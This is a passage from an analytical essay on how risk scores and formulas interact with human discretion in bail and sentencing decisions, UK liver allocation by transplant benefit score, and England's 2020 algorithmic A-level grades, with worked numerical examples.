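The trend line is the step most open to doubt, because it estimates outcomes that nobody observed. But the extrapolation was short, since many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case or worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

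The judges chose poorly whom to jail. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. This implies a rate of about 9% among the people they jailed, well below the rate among those they released. The 9% is rough, because a small error in the estimate for all defendants would change it a lot. Releasing everyone would have raised misconduct slightly, from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, but it would also have freed the other 17 people.

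### What the better judges did differently

The good results of the top 10% do not seem to be luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges were stronger, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

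The difference came from how the judges used facts that the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's decisions using only the recorded facts, then compared the judges' performance with that of their model. The stronger judges did better than their model, so the extra facts must have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the extra facts distracted them.

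The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither is a strong sign of risk. They also relied more on money bail, which requires a guess about what a defendant can afford. The stronger judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race.

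The researchers also looked at how judges' release rates changed after they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A judge can learn almost nothing about the next defendant from such a case, but the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate did not change noticeably.

The results support both sides of the argument about contextual judgement. People can notice facts that a form leaves out and use them well, as defenders of discretion claim. But most of the judges who tried to do so made their decisions worse, and they could not have known this from their own perspective. The estimates are also too imprecise to identify the best 10% of judges reliably, so a court could not simply leave the overrides to them.

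The law in this city did not permit the other 90% of judges to pursue any aim besides preventing misconduct, and they could consider a defendant's circumstances only as evidence of risk. Angelova and colleagues also tested several other aims, and found similar results when they counted only violent crimes or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants, so the less accurate ones were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. These tests cannot exclude every private motive, but a bail judge who acted on one would still be failing at the task the law set.

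### Why Virginia's judges spared the young

The same test would be unfair at a sentencing hearing, where judges may legitimately care about more than risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the earlier version of Virginia's form, which the state introduced in 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences. They found that judges changed their sentences in response to the form, but that public safety did not detectably improve and incarceration did not fall.

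In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the form influenced judges by comparing defendants just below the threshold, for whom it recommended an alternative to prison or jail, with nearly identical defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. To measure the form's overall effect, they compared eligible defendants before and after 2002 with defendants to whom the form never applied. Judges became more lenient with people who had low scores but harsher with people who had high ones, so the total amount of incarceration stayed the same. New convictions should have fallen if the form had moved prison places to the people most likely to reoffend, but they did not.

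This is partly because judges declined to follow the form for young people. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to avoid prison and jail. The form still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed it in every case, the increase would have been 15 points, and young defendants' sentences would have grown by about half relative to older defendants' sentences.

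Scoring these judges on prediction alone makes them look incompetent, because they seemed to ignore age, one of the best predictors of crime, but it doesn't measure how well they judged blame. A judge can know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment than a man of 40 who committed the same theft. Young people are more impulsive and more easily led by their friends, and this immaturity makes them more likely to reoffend but also less to blame, because they had less control over what they did.

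A simple formula shows what follows. Suppose a judge sets the sentence by

*sentence* = *αr* + *βb*,

where *r* is the offender's risk, *b* is how much the offender is to blame, and *α* and *β* are the weights that the judge gives them. If being young raises *r* by 10 points and lowers *b* by 10 points, the sentence changes by 10(*α* − *β*). It gets longer if the judge cares more about risk and shorter if the judge cares more about blame. Two judges can therefore agree about every fact and every forecast and still disagree about whether youth calls for more prison or less. A form that measures only risk in effect sets *β* to zero.

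The form may also have failed to reduce crime because reoffending is very hard to predict. Even under good conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's own models explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Judges also seem to have lost interest in the form over time, and one told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that prison was cancelling out the benefit by making people more likely to offend.

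Judges' departures also varied by race, which is harder to defend than leniency to the young because race, unlike youth, has no bearing on blame. Among defendants with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to show leniency to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. In the courts that responded most to the form, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to those of white defendants, partly because their scores were higher and partly because judges made fewer exceptions for them.

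### How a recommendation changes the cost of leniency

Judges also have to think about how their decisions could affect their own careers. If a judge releases someone who then commits a murder, the newspapers may report it and the judge may lose office, but no one will ever find out if the judge detains someone who would have done nothing wrong.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky that separates this concern from the judge's forecast. The state's bail judges already had access to each defendant's risk level, which was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information and should have made no difference if they cared only about information.

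In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when

*q* × *c*ᴅ < *p* × *c*ᴍ.

Here *q* is the chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, and *c*ᴅ is the harm that detention does to the judge's reputation. On the other side, *p* is the chance of misconduct if the judge does not require money bail, and *c*ᴍ is the blame the judge would face for it. Suppose *q* is 0.5, *c*ᴅ is 2, *p* is 0.15 and *c*ᴍ is 10. The left side is 1 and the right side is 1.5, so the judge requires money bail. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, *c*ᴍ might fall to 6. The right side is then 0.9, and the judge releases the same defendant without money bail, even though the risk of misconduct is still 15%.

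Kentucky's judges behaved much as this model predicts. Albright compared about 131,000 cases before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the control group. In the raw comparison, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50%. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had not looked at the risk level before, since the new law also required them to consider it. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. The rate of lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, even though any judge could already see that they were low-risk.

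Virginia's separate form for sex offenders had a similar effect. It could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges some protection from political criticism for lenient sentences, and several judges told them the same.

Recommendations therefore influence judges as well as informing them, which gives whoever sets the threshold considerable power. Kentucky's threshold produced a recommendation of release without money bail for 90% of defendants, although judges had previously released only 32% this way. According to Albright, the state could have used the same scores to match what judges were already doing by setting the threshold at 4 points on its scale, but it chose 14. This influence also makes overrides harder to interpret, because a judge who follows the advice may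 be avoiding blame rather than agreeing with it.

### Telling a bad forecast from another aim

A judge who overrides a risk score may be predicting less accurately than the score, or may be trying to do something other than predict, and accuracy is a measure only of prediction. Inaccurate overrides could be treated as mistakes in the bail study because the law gave judges a single aim. In Virginia, counting new convictions can show how much leniency to the young reduced public safety, but not whether the leniency was wrong.

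Stevenson and Doleac offer some evidence about the judges' reasons. They built a second risk score from the records and found that it did not help explain when judges departed from the first, so there is no sign that judges were responding to a better measure of risk. Judges were more likely to spare defendants who were young, female or unemployed, which fits a concern with blame or hardship. This evidence is suggestive, but the reasons are still inferred from the judges' behaviour.

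A court could get better evidence by asking judges to write down their own forecast before they see the score. Suppose a judge spares 100 people for whom the form recommended prison, and according to the form 40 of them will reoffend.

| The judge's forecast | What happens | Likely reason for the overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 20 will reoffend | 20 reoffend | The judge knew something the form did not |
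| 20 will reoffend | 40 reoffend | The judge predicted badly |
| 40 will reoffend | 40 reoffend | The judge had another aim |

Judges might adjust their forecasts to justify a decision they had already made. An experiment could check for this by telling some judges how often young people with the same record reoffend. The information should reduce their leniency if they had underestimated the risk, but have little effect if they were lenient because they thought young people were less to blame for their crimes. To test whether fear of criticism affects decisions, a court could change who is held responsible for them without changing the information judges receive, as Kentucky did, though not as an experiment.

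Even if a judge turned out to have another aim, that aim might not be a good one. Judges can legitimately consider an offender's immaturity at sentencing, but not their own sympathy for people who resemble them. Whether to allow an override is a separate question, which depends on the stakes and on how often the people who make overrides are right.

### Software that compares sentences

Some courts try to make judges more consistent by showing them what other judges have done. In 2020 China's Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar past cases in several situations, including when the law gives no clear rule. If the search finds one of the court's official guiding cases, judges should normally follow it, but other past decisions are only for reference. Some Chinese courts have also used software that compares a draft judgment with earlier ones and warns the judge if the sentence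 differs too much from them. A more modest American proposal, *Judges on the Benchmark*, would give judges regular feedback on how their sentencing compares with their colleagues'.

Feedback on a judge's average sentence is easier to justify than a warning about a single case. If judges in one courthouse receive cases at random and one of them sentences 30% more harshly than the rest, the defendants cannot explain the difference. A single unusual sentence might be a mistake or the right response to an unusual defendant, and software can tell these apart only if it compares the features that matter. A program that matched Ruth with other thieves by previous convictions and the value of what they stole would flag a lenient sentence as an anomaly. If the judge then raised the sentence to avoid the warning, the court's consistency figures would improve, but Ruth would go to prison because the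 program had compared her with people who mostly had not lost their homes.

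## Medicine: allocating organs by expected benefit

A judge can spare Ruth without sending anyone else to prison in her place. But doctors who give a liver to one patient withhold it from others who could have used it, so an exception for one person usually disadvantages another. Since 2018, the UK has used a formula to compare patients' claims to donated livers, and has kept several ways to bypass it.

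### Need, utility and benefit

Before 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, offered most livers to the transplant centre for the donor's area. According to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, doctors at that centre then chose the patient. There are seven centres, so a patient's chances could depend on where the donor had died and which doctors chose.

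The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the service considered for a national scheme. Allocating by need gives the liver to the patient most likely to die without it, allocating by utility to the patient likely to live longest with it, and allocating by benefit to the patient whose life it would extend the most. These goals often favour different people, since the sickest patients may not live long after surgery and the patients who would do best may be able to wait.

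A working group began comparing these options in 2013. It wanted the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). In a simulation described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life. The scheme began on 20 March 2018.

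### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

When a liver becomes available, a computer ranks the eligible patients in five steps:

1. It selects patients with a suitable blood group whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's.
2. One statistical model predicts how long each patient would survive over the next five years without a transplant.
3. Another model predicts how long each would survive over the same five years with this particular liver.
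4. The computer subtracts the first prediction from the second. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score.
5. The service offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. The patient's doctors have 45 minutes to accept it, and if they decline, the offer passes to the next patient.

The models use 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood test results and the size of any tumour, and six about the donor, such as age and diabetes. A patient's rank can therefore change from one liver to the next. If *S*₁(*t*) is the chance of being alive after *t* years with the transplant and *S*₀(*t*) is the chance without it, then

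*score* = ∫₀⁵ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*.

This is the extra time the patient can expect to be alive during the next five years. The survival figures below are invented.

| Chance of being alive after | Margaret, 63, no transplant | Margaret, transplant | Daniel, 30, no transplant | Daniel, transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 years | 10% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
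| 3 years | 0% | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| 4 years | 0% | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| 5 years | 0% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Expected years alive, out of five | 1.0 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Each figure in the last row is the sum of five yearly averages, each taken from the chances at the start and end of that year. Margaret gains 3.3 years and Daniel gains 1.8, so the liver goes to Margaret, although Daniel would live slightly longer with it. The real score counts days, so Margaret would score about 1,200 and Daniel about 660.

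The score applies only to livers donated after brain death, and several groups come ahead of patients ranked by score, including people who will die very soon without a transplant. Of roughly 6,600 liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, about 2,400 used a liver that doctors had accepted for a patient ranked by score.

### Deaths and waiting times since 2018

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, follows adults who joined the ordinary waiting list. The table shows what had happened to them a year later. Patients not accounted for in the table had left the list for other reasons.

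| Outcome within a year | Joined 2016/17 | Joined 2018/19 | Joined 2020/21 | Joined 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a transplant | 71% | 74% | 61% | 61% |
| Died, or left the list because they got worse | 11% | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| Still on the list | 14% | 16% | 20% | 26% |

In the scheme's first year, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant fell by almost half, and survival in the year after a transplant has not changed significantly since. The pandemic explains much of the bad result for 2020/21. In 2023/24 fewer of these patients died or deteriorated than before the scheme, even though far fewer received a transplant, as one would expect if livers were going to the people in most danger.

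The two-year figures are less encouraging. Before the scheme, 12% to 14% of patients died or deteriorated within two years of joining the list. The share fell to 9% for patients who joined in the scheme's first two years, but was 12% for those who joined in 2022/23. The scheme may therefore have delayed some deaths from the first year on the list to the second. A comparison over time also cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of changes in the supply of livers or in the patients.

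A national program can also spread a mistake to every centre at once. In September 2019 an untested change to the software altered how many patients appeared in the rankings and stayed in place for eight days.

### Why older patients score higher

After the scheme began, a larger share of livers went to older patients, and death rates became more equal across age groups. In a study published in 2024, researchers tried to find out why by modelling the scores of people with chronic liver disease. They used synthetic data and the records of 2,093 patients seen at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023.

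Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had equally severe disease, with a median score of 56 on the UK's standard scale in both groups. But the median benefit score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger. Nearly all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days.

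Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even with a disease severity below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a severity above 60 to expect one. The American and Eurotransplant systems, used for comparison, did not favour either age group.

These results could be due to a bad prediction, a bad objective or both. If older people with the same blood results do die much sooner, the score is working as its designers intended. But the researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate. One possible source of bias is that patients leave the list when they receive a transplant, so the data don't include how long they would have survived without one. The child-welfare agency in the earlier example had a similar problem, because its data didn't include the harm that its help had prevented.

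The objection to this objective is that it counts only the first five years. Suppose that with a transplant Margaret would live another 12 years on average and Daniel another 30. Over their whole lifetimes, Daniel would gain much more from the liver. This does not settle who should have it, because the other patient may receive a later one. Suppose a second liver arrives in a year. Without the first, Daniel has an 80% chance of being alive to receive it, but Margaret has only a 40% chance. Assume that waiting does not shorten the life a transplant gives.

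| Second liver arrives after | Total expected years if Margaret goes first | Total expected years if Daniel goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36.9 | 35.5 |
| 3 years | 26.1 | 31.0 |

Giving Margaret the first liver is better if Daniel then waits one year, but worse if he waits three. The five-year limit therefore does most harm when younger patients wait a long time, and the monitoring figures show that more people are still on the list after a year than was the case before the scheme. A score calculated for one liver at a time cannot account for these waits.

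### The patient groups and the official review

In April 2025 seven patient organisations sent the service a joint submission, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They said the five-year limit was adopted because longer-term data were lacking, and that it underestimated the benefit to younger people. They asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for the service to explain it more clearly to patients. The groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but wanted the scheme to consider quality of life as well. One patient, who waited over three years and had a transplant at 39, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The score counts those years the same as healthy ones. The groups acknowledged that quality of life is hard to compare across diseases.

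An official review was already under way, and PSC Support responded to its draft report in September 2025. The charity supports people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft recommended a simpler score that started from need and included quality of life. It also recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable and let patients appeal their priority. The charity complained that changes the service had agreed to more than five years earlier were still not in place. Around the end of 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that work on implementation would follow.

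Switching from benefit to need would not by itself help Daniel, because Margaret is likely to die sooner without a transplant and so ranks ahead of him on need too. He gains only if the new score ignores age, so that two people with the same test results rank equally. If age does predict death on the waiting list, some older patients will probably die because the score leaves it out. The review's supporters could reply that young people have lived less, or that a patient's place in the queue should depend on the disease. These are moral reasons for ignoring age even if it predicts death well, and better data cannot show whether they are good reasons.

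### Livers that bypass the score

Some people need a transplant for reasons that predicted survival does not capture, and the UK calls their conditions variant syndromes. One patient in the joint submission had an itch so severe that she could hardly sleep or keep a job, but people with such symptoms may not be close to death. PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* explains that the benefit score is not appropriate for this group.

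The scheme gives patients with variant syndromes a separate queue, ranked by waiting time. When a liver reaches the ordinary adult list, the computer randomly chooses how to offer it, with a 90% chance of using the benefit score and a 10% chance of using the separate queue. The 10% reflects these patients' share of new registrations. The draw has worked as intended, sending 491 of 4,910 livers to the separate queue.

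This exception covers a category of patients, so no doctor has to argue for a particular person. It also avoids deciding how many days of life an unbearable itch is worth. But somebody still had to decide that a group with 10% of the registrations should get 10% of the offers, and a group's claim could be stronger or weaker than its size suggests.

The UK still leaves the allocation of many livers to doctors' judgement. When doctors declare a donor dead because the heart has stopped, the service offers the liver to a nearby centre, which can choose any suitable patient on its list. Most centres pick the patient in greatest need, but they also consider how well the liver and patient match. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors can give them to patients who have missed out under the scoring system. This freedom could also lead two centres to treat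 similar patients differently, which was one drawback of the old system.

### The National Appeals Panel

A patient must meet national criteria to join the waiting list. Since 2011, doctors have been able to ask the National Appeals Panel to admit a patient who does not meet them. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, but the centre making the request cannot vote on it, and approval normally takes four votes. The panel usually looks for a better than even chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also have either a more than 9% risk of dying within a year without a transplant, or a poor quality of life that treatment cannot improve.

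A review published in 2026 covered all 149 appeals from the panel's first ten years. Of the 139 adult appeals, the panel approved 118 and refused 19, and two were withdrawn. It approved all ten appeals for children. Of the 118 approved adults, 95 received a transplant, and their survival rate was 98% after one year and 90% after five. NHS Blood and Transplant reports national rates of about 95% and 83% for adults having a first, non-emergency transplant.

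These results are good evidence that the ordinary criteria excluded people who could do well. The comparison with the national rates is less informative because the appeal patients were younger, with a median age of 39, compared with about 55 for new patients on the ordinary adult list. The survival figures also leave out the 23 approved adults who never received a transplant, including two who died waiting and ten who left the list because they got worse.

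The results do not show that the panel was right to refuse the other 19. None of them received a transplant after the appeal, so nobody knows how long they would have lived with one. Twelve had cancer, and published evidence suggested that several of the cancers would return, which may well justify those refusals. But that evidence comes from other patients, not from the survival of those the panel approved. A panel that was far too strict would also have excellent results, because it would accept only the safest cases. If the approved patients had a 90% chance of surviving five years, a refused patient might still have had an 80% chance, well above the panel's threshold.

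In the study of bail judges, researchers could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved because some judges released nearly everyone. The UK has only one panel, so researchers have no more lenient one to compare it with, but they could look at what happened to similar patients in countries that accept them for transplant. A refusal may still be right if the liver did more good for somebody else, so they would also need to estimate what happened to the patients who received the livers instead.

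Successful appeals can also lead to better rules. Two of the children had liver disease caused by sickle cell disease, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2025) has since added this condition to the national criteria. Doctors treating such patients may no longer need to appeal.

### American review boards

The UK panel decides only who may join the list, so a young patient who is already on it but whose score is too low to be offered an organ cannot appeal to the panel. American review boards, by contrast, can change a patient's priority.

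In the US, the first offers of a donor liver generally go to the most urgent patients within a certain distance of the donor's hospital, according to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplants. For adults, urgency depends on a score called MELD, which is calculated mainly from blood tests. *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Updates Related to Transplant Oncology*, from the national transplant network (OPTN), describes a board of transplant doctors who consider requests for patients whose score understates their urgency. These are broken-leg cases, in which a doctor knows something important that the formula leaves out.

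Many exceptions also follow set rules. According to UNOS, a non-profit transplant organisation, everyone with certain common conditions, including some liver cancers, can receive the same standard exception score. Other requests go to one of three specialist panels, which cover adult liver cancer, other adult conditions and children. Doctors can appeal against a refusal, initially to the same reviewers (OPTN, 2022).

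Extra points for one patient push others down the list. When many patients have exceptions, those without them need higher scores to receive a liver, and their doctors have more reason to ask for exceptions too. OPTN (2017) calls this rise in scores "MELD inflation". It proposed replacing the regional boards with a national one and giving standard exceptions a fixed score just below the typical score of local transplant recipients. Patients with exceptions would then have a realistic chance of a liver without automatically going ahead of everyone else.

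A national board has not removed all the noise. Some Americans register at two transplant centres, and OPTN (2025) discussed a complaint that the same patient can receive a different exception score at each. The person who complained argued that the score should depend on the patient's risk of illness and death, not on which centre applied or which reviewers read the request. This is a clear example of noise, because contextual judgement could not explain why the same person's condition was more urgent at one centre than at another.

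At another meeting, in June 2025, the chair asked whether the board could automatically approve requests for diagnoses that reviewers nearly always accept (OPTN, 2025). That would save time and remove some disagreement. But a high approval rate partly reflects which cases doctors choose to submit, and they might submit weaker ones if they knew nobody would review them.

### Compassion and the rule of rescue

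Mercy in sentencing reduces a burden that the offender deserves, but nobody on a transplant list deserves liver failure. Compassion for one patient gives no reason to prefer that patient to another who is just as ill. A merciful sentence can harm other people, for instance if the offender commits another crime, but often it harms nobody. Making an exception for one transplant patient leaves another without that liver, unless nobody else could have used it.

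People feel a strong duty to save an identifiable person from imminent death, even when the same resources would do more good elsewhere. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen called this the rule of rescue in 1986. *Benefit in liver transplantation* reports a similar attitude in a survey of medical staff, patients, students and university employees. Most respondents would accept removing a patient from the transplant list for being too ill only if the risk of dying within a year was 50%, twice the death rate in the year after a liver transplant in Germany.

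The main objection is that patients whom nobody can identify have just as strong a claim to a liver as those in the news. Suppose that ten livers could go either to ten well-publicised patients, each with a 40% chance of surviving with a transplant, or to ten others, each with an 80% chance, and that anyone without a liver will die. Choosing the publicised patients would save four people on average instead of eight, but it might be impossible to say who the four extra people who died were. The patient who was next in line might get a later liver, which would delay somebody else, and the death might come months afterwards at another hospital.

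Defenders of rescue can answer that urgency matters even if publicity does not. A patient who will die this week has only one chance, while someone who can wait may have several. Public trust matters too, because transplants depend on donors, and people may be less willing to donate if doctors seem to abandon the dying. The UK scheme accounts for urgency by putting patients with days to live ahead of everyone else. Anyone in that condition qualifies, with or without a sympathetic story, and these patients are ranked by when they registered.

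The scheme also allows some negotiation when time is short. If a patient becomes super-urgent after another centre has accepted a liver, the patient's doctors can ask that centre to give it up. Once the patient due to receive the liver knows about the offer, the centre should not withdraw it unless both surgeons agree. Surgeons who want a liver for a super-urgent patient lower in the order must talk to the centres whose patients rank higher. In both cases, the doctor seeking an exception has to discuss it with a doctor whose own patient might lose the liver.

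Identifiable patients can also draw attention to a rule that is unfair to many others. On 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would receive much higher priority for suitable adult hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had been waiting five times longer than adults, and that the old rules placed them behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. The new rule will help children whose families never spoke to a journalist, but some adults will wait longer, and it may never be possible to identify them.

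## Education: standardised grades and special circumstances

Unlike giving a patient a liver, giving a pupil a good exam mark doesn't normally leave fewer for others. But in 2020, England graded its school-leavers in a way that made top grades scarce within each school. On 18 March, the government cancelled that summer's A-levels, the exams English universities mainly use to choose students at 18, because of the pandemic. It asked Ofqual, the exams regulator, to find a way to calculate grades and to keep the national results similar to those of earlier years.

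### From a school's record to a pupil's grade

For each subject, teachers sent the exam boards the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the model turned these into results. Except in small classes, the model used the teachers' rankings but not their grades.

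1. The model starts with the school's results in the subject over the previous three years.
2. National data show how pupils with different results at GCSE, the exams they take at about 16, usually do in that A-level.
3. The model applies this national pattern to the school's past pupils and to its current ones. The difference is how much better or worse the current group should do.
4. It adds the difference to the school's past results to predict the share of pupils at each grade.
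5. It gives out the predicted grades in the teachers' rank order.
6. A final step shifts the grade boundaries for the whole country to bring national results close to a national prediction.

For each grade *k*, the prediction in the fourth step is

*Pₖ* = *cₖ* + *r*(*qₖ* − *pₖ*).

Here *c* is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade or better, and *p* and *q* are the shares that the national pattern predicts for its past and current pupils. The weight *r* is the proportion of pupils with GCSE results on file, taking the lower of the past and current figures. A pupil's own GCSE results matter only because they slightly change the prediction for the whole group.

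### The best pupil at a weak school

Suppose Priya is one of 20 pupils taking chemistry at a school where none of the 60 pupils in the past three years got an A*, the top grade. Her GCSE results put her in the top decile nationally, and her teachers rank her first. All the other pupils, past and present, are in the fifth decile from the top, and no records are missing, so *r* is 1. In Ofqual's illustrative figures, 36.1% of pupils in the top decile get an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth.

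| Share of pupils reaching the grade | A* | A or better | B or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past results at the school (*c*) | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| National pattern, past pupils (*p*) | 0.5% | 6.7% | 26.3% |
| National pattern, current pupils (*q*) | 2.3% | 10.3% | 29.7% |
| Prediction for 2020 (*P*) | 1.8% | 8.6% | 28.4% |

In a class of 20, 1.8% comes to 0.36 of an A*. The model gives the top-ranked pupil an A* only if this figure is at least 0.5, so Priya gets an A. She is close enough to the boundary that the final national step might still raise her grade to an A*.

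Now suppose the school had one pupil with GCSEs like Priya's in each of the three earlier years, and all three missed an A*. The national pattern is then the same for past and current pupils, so the adjustment is zero and the predicted share of A*s is 0%. Only a very large shift in the national boundaries could give Priya an A*. Her teachers may know that she is much better than those three pupils, but they have already ranked her first and can do nothing more to raise her grade.

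In PoliticsHome's *The unconscious bias of standardised grades*, the chair of Parliament's Education Committee warned of a similar case, a pupil predicted three A*s at a school where nobody had ever got above a C. Ofqual had looked for such pupils before results day. According to Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, a search based on GCSE results flagged 0.4% of entries and one based on teachers' grades flagged 0.3%. But nobody could know what these pupils would have achieved, and it was often unclear, even after a closer look at individual cases, whether the model had harmed them. Ofqual therefore left them to appeal after they received their results.

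This was a reasonable conclusion about the statistics, but it put the burden on the pupils. Cen and Raghavan's duty to check for exceptions before applying a rule would have required somebody to look at the flagged cases first. In the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), an MP asked why Ofqual had not got schools to identify these pupils, as schools already do in university references. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, replied that the cases needed human judgement, and that Ofqual had been exploring ways to tell pupils on results day that they probably had a good case for appeal.

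### Why small classes did better

The results of three or four pupils are a poor guide to how the next three or four will do. Ofqual therefore measured the size of each class by the harmonic mean of its current and past entries,

*h* = 1 / (0.5/*n*₂₀₂₀ + 0.5/*n*ₚₐₛₜ).

If *h* was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the statistical prediction determined how many of each grade the class received. Between 5 and 15, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − *h*)/10. A school with 8 pupils in 2020 and 24 over the previous three years had an *h* of 12, so its teachers' grades counted for 30% and the prediction for 70%.

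Teachers' grades were generous on average, so small classes did well. About 72% of the schools and colleges entering pupils for Latin fell below the lower threshold, compared with 9% for mathematics. Among pupils with GCSE records, the share getting an A* was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin and 0.2 points above in mathematics. At private schools, which often have small classes, the share of grades at A or above rose from 43.9% to 48.6%. At sixth-form and further education colleges, where classes are often large, it rose from 20.5% to 20.8%.

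Ofqual had considered lowering everyone else's grades to keep the national total the same, but rejected this because pupils in large classes would have received lower grades to offset the generosity of other pupils' teachers. Its choice was better than that alternative. Treating the classes differently is also statistically defensible, because predictions are less reliable for small classes, but the number of pupils studying Latin at a school does not indicate how good any of them is at it.

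### The case for adjusting teachers' grades

The model lowered 39.1% of A-level grades, or about 281,000, nearly all of them by one grade. It left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. The teachers' grades were unusually high, so lowering many of them did not necessarily make the model harsh. Under the teachers' grades, the share of A*s would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 64.9%. Between 2018 and 2019, the share at A or above had changed by only about one percentage point.

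Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how each pupil would do on a good day. This is a natural way to read the task, but in a real exam some pupils have a bad day. Schools also differed in how generous they were. If one school gave As to pupils who would have got Bs at another, using both schools' grades would have been unfair to pupils at the stricter school. Earlier research suggested that teachers were better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, so keeping the rankings and replacing the grades was sensible. But the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS response to Education Select Committee exam grades* (2020) warned that rankings were very uncertain for pupils near the middle.

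Taylor gave MPs an example that explains why a sensible idea angered so many pupils. Imagine 1,000 pupils who each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them can reasonably consider themselves A-grade pupils, but in a normal year 200 of them would get a B. A model that has to reproduce a normal year's results must therefore mark down 200 of them.

If the rankings contain no information about which pupils would have missed an A, the model in effect lowers grades at random. It will then lower the grades of 160 pupils who would have got an A, and its predictions will be correct for only 680 of the 1,000. Giving everyone an A would be correct for 800. Better rankings would make the model more accurate, but keeping national results stable can require less accurate individual predictions.

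In tests on 2019 data, which excluded schools with fewer than ten entries, the model predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual compared this accuracy favourably with the consistency of ordinary marking. But the comparison assumed that the teachers' rankings were correct, and an error of one grade can still lose a student a university place.

There was also a dispute about whether the model disadvantaged poorer pupils. The Education Committee cited government figures showing that the share of poorer pupils with a C or above was 10.4 percentage points lower under the model than under their teachers' grades, compared with 8.3 points lower for better-off pupils. Ofqual answered that the final grades are what matter, and that the differences between groups had changed about as much as in a normal year. Both claims could be true if teachers had been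 more generous to poorer pupils. But Ofqual's answer is about groups, so it does not show whether an individual poorer pupil's grade was right.

The model kept national results stable, with 27.6% of grades at A or above, about 2.4 points higher than in 2019. It was also meant to make a grade represent the same standard at every school, and it probably removed some of the differences in generosity between teachers. But two pupils who would have written identical exam papers could get different grades because earlier pupils had done better at one school than at the other. Under individual fairness, this would be acceptable only if the schools' records counted as a relevant difference between the pupils, which would be very hard to justify to Priya.

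### Appeals and withdrawal

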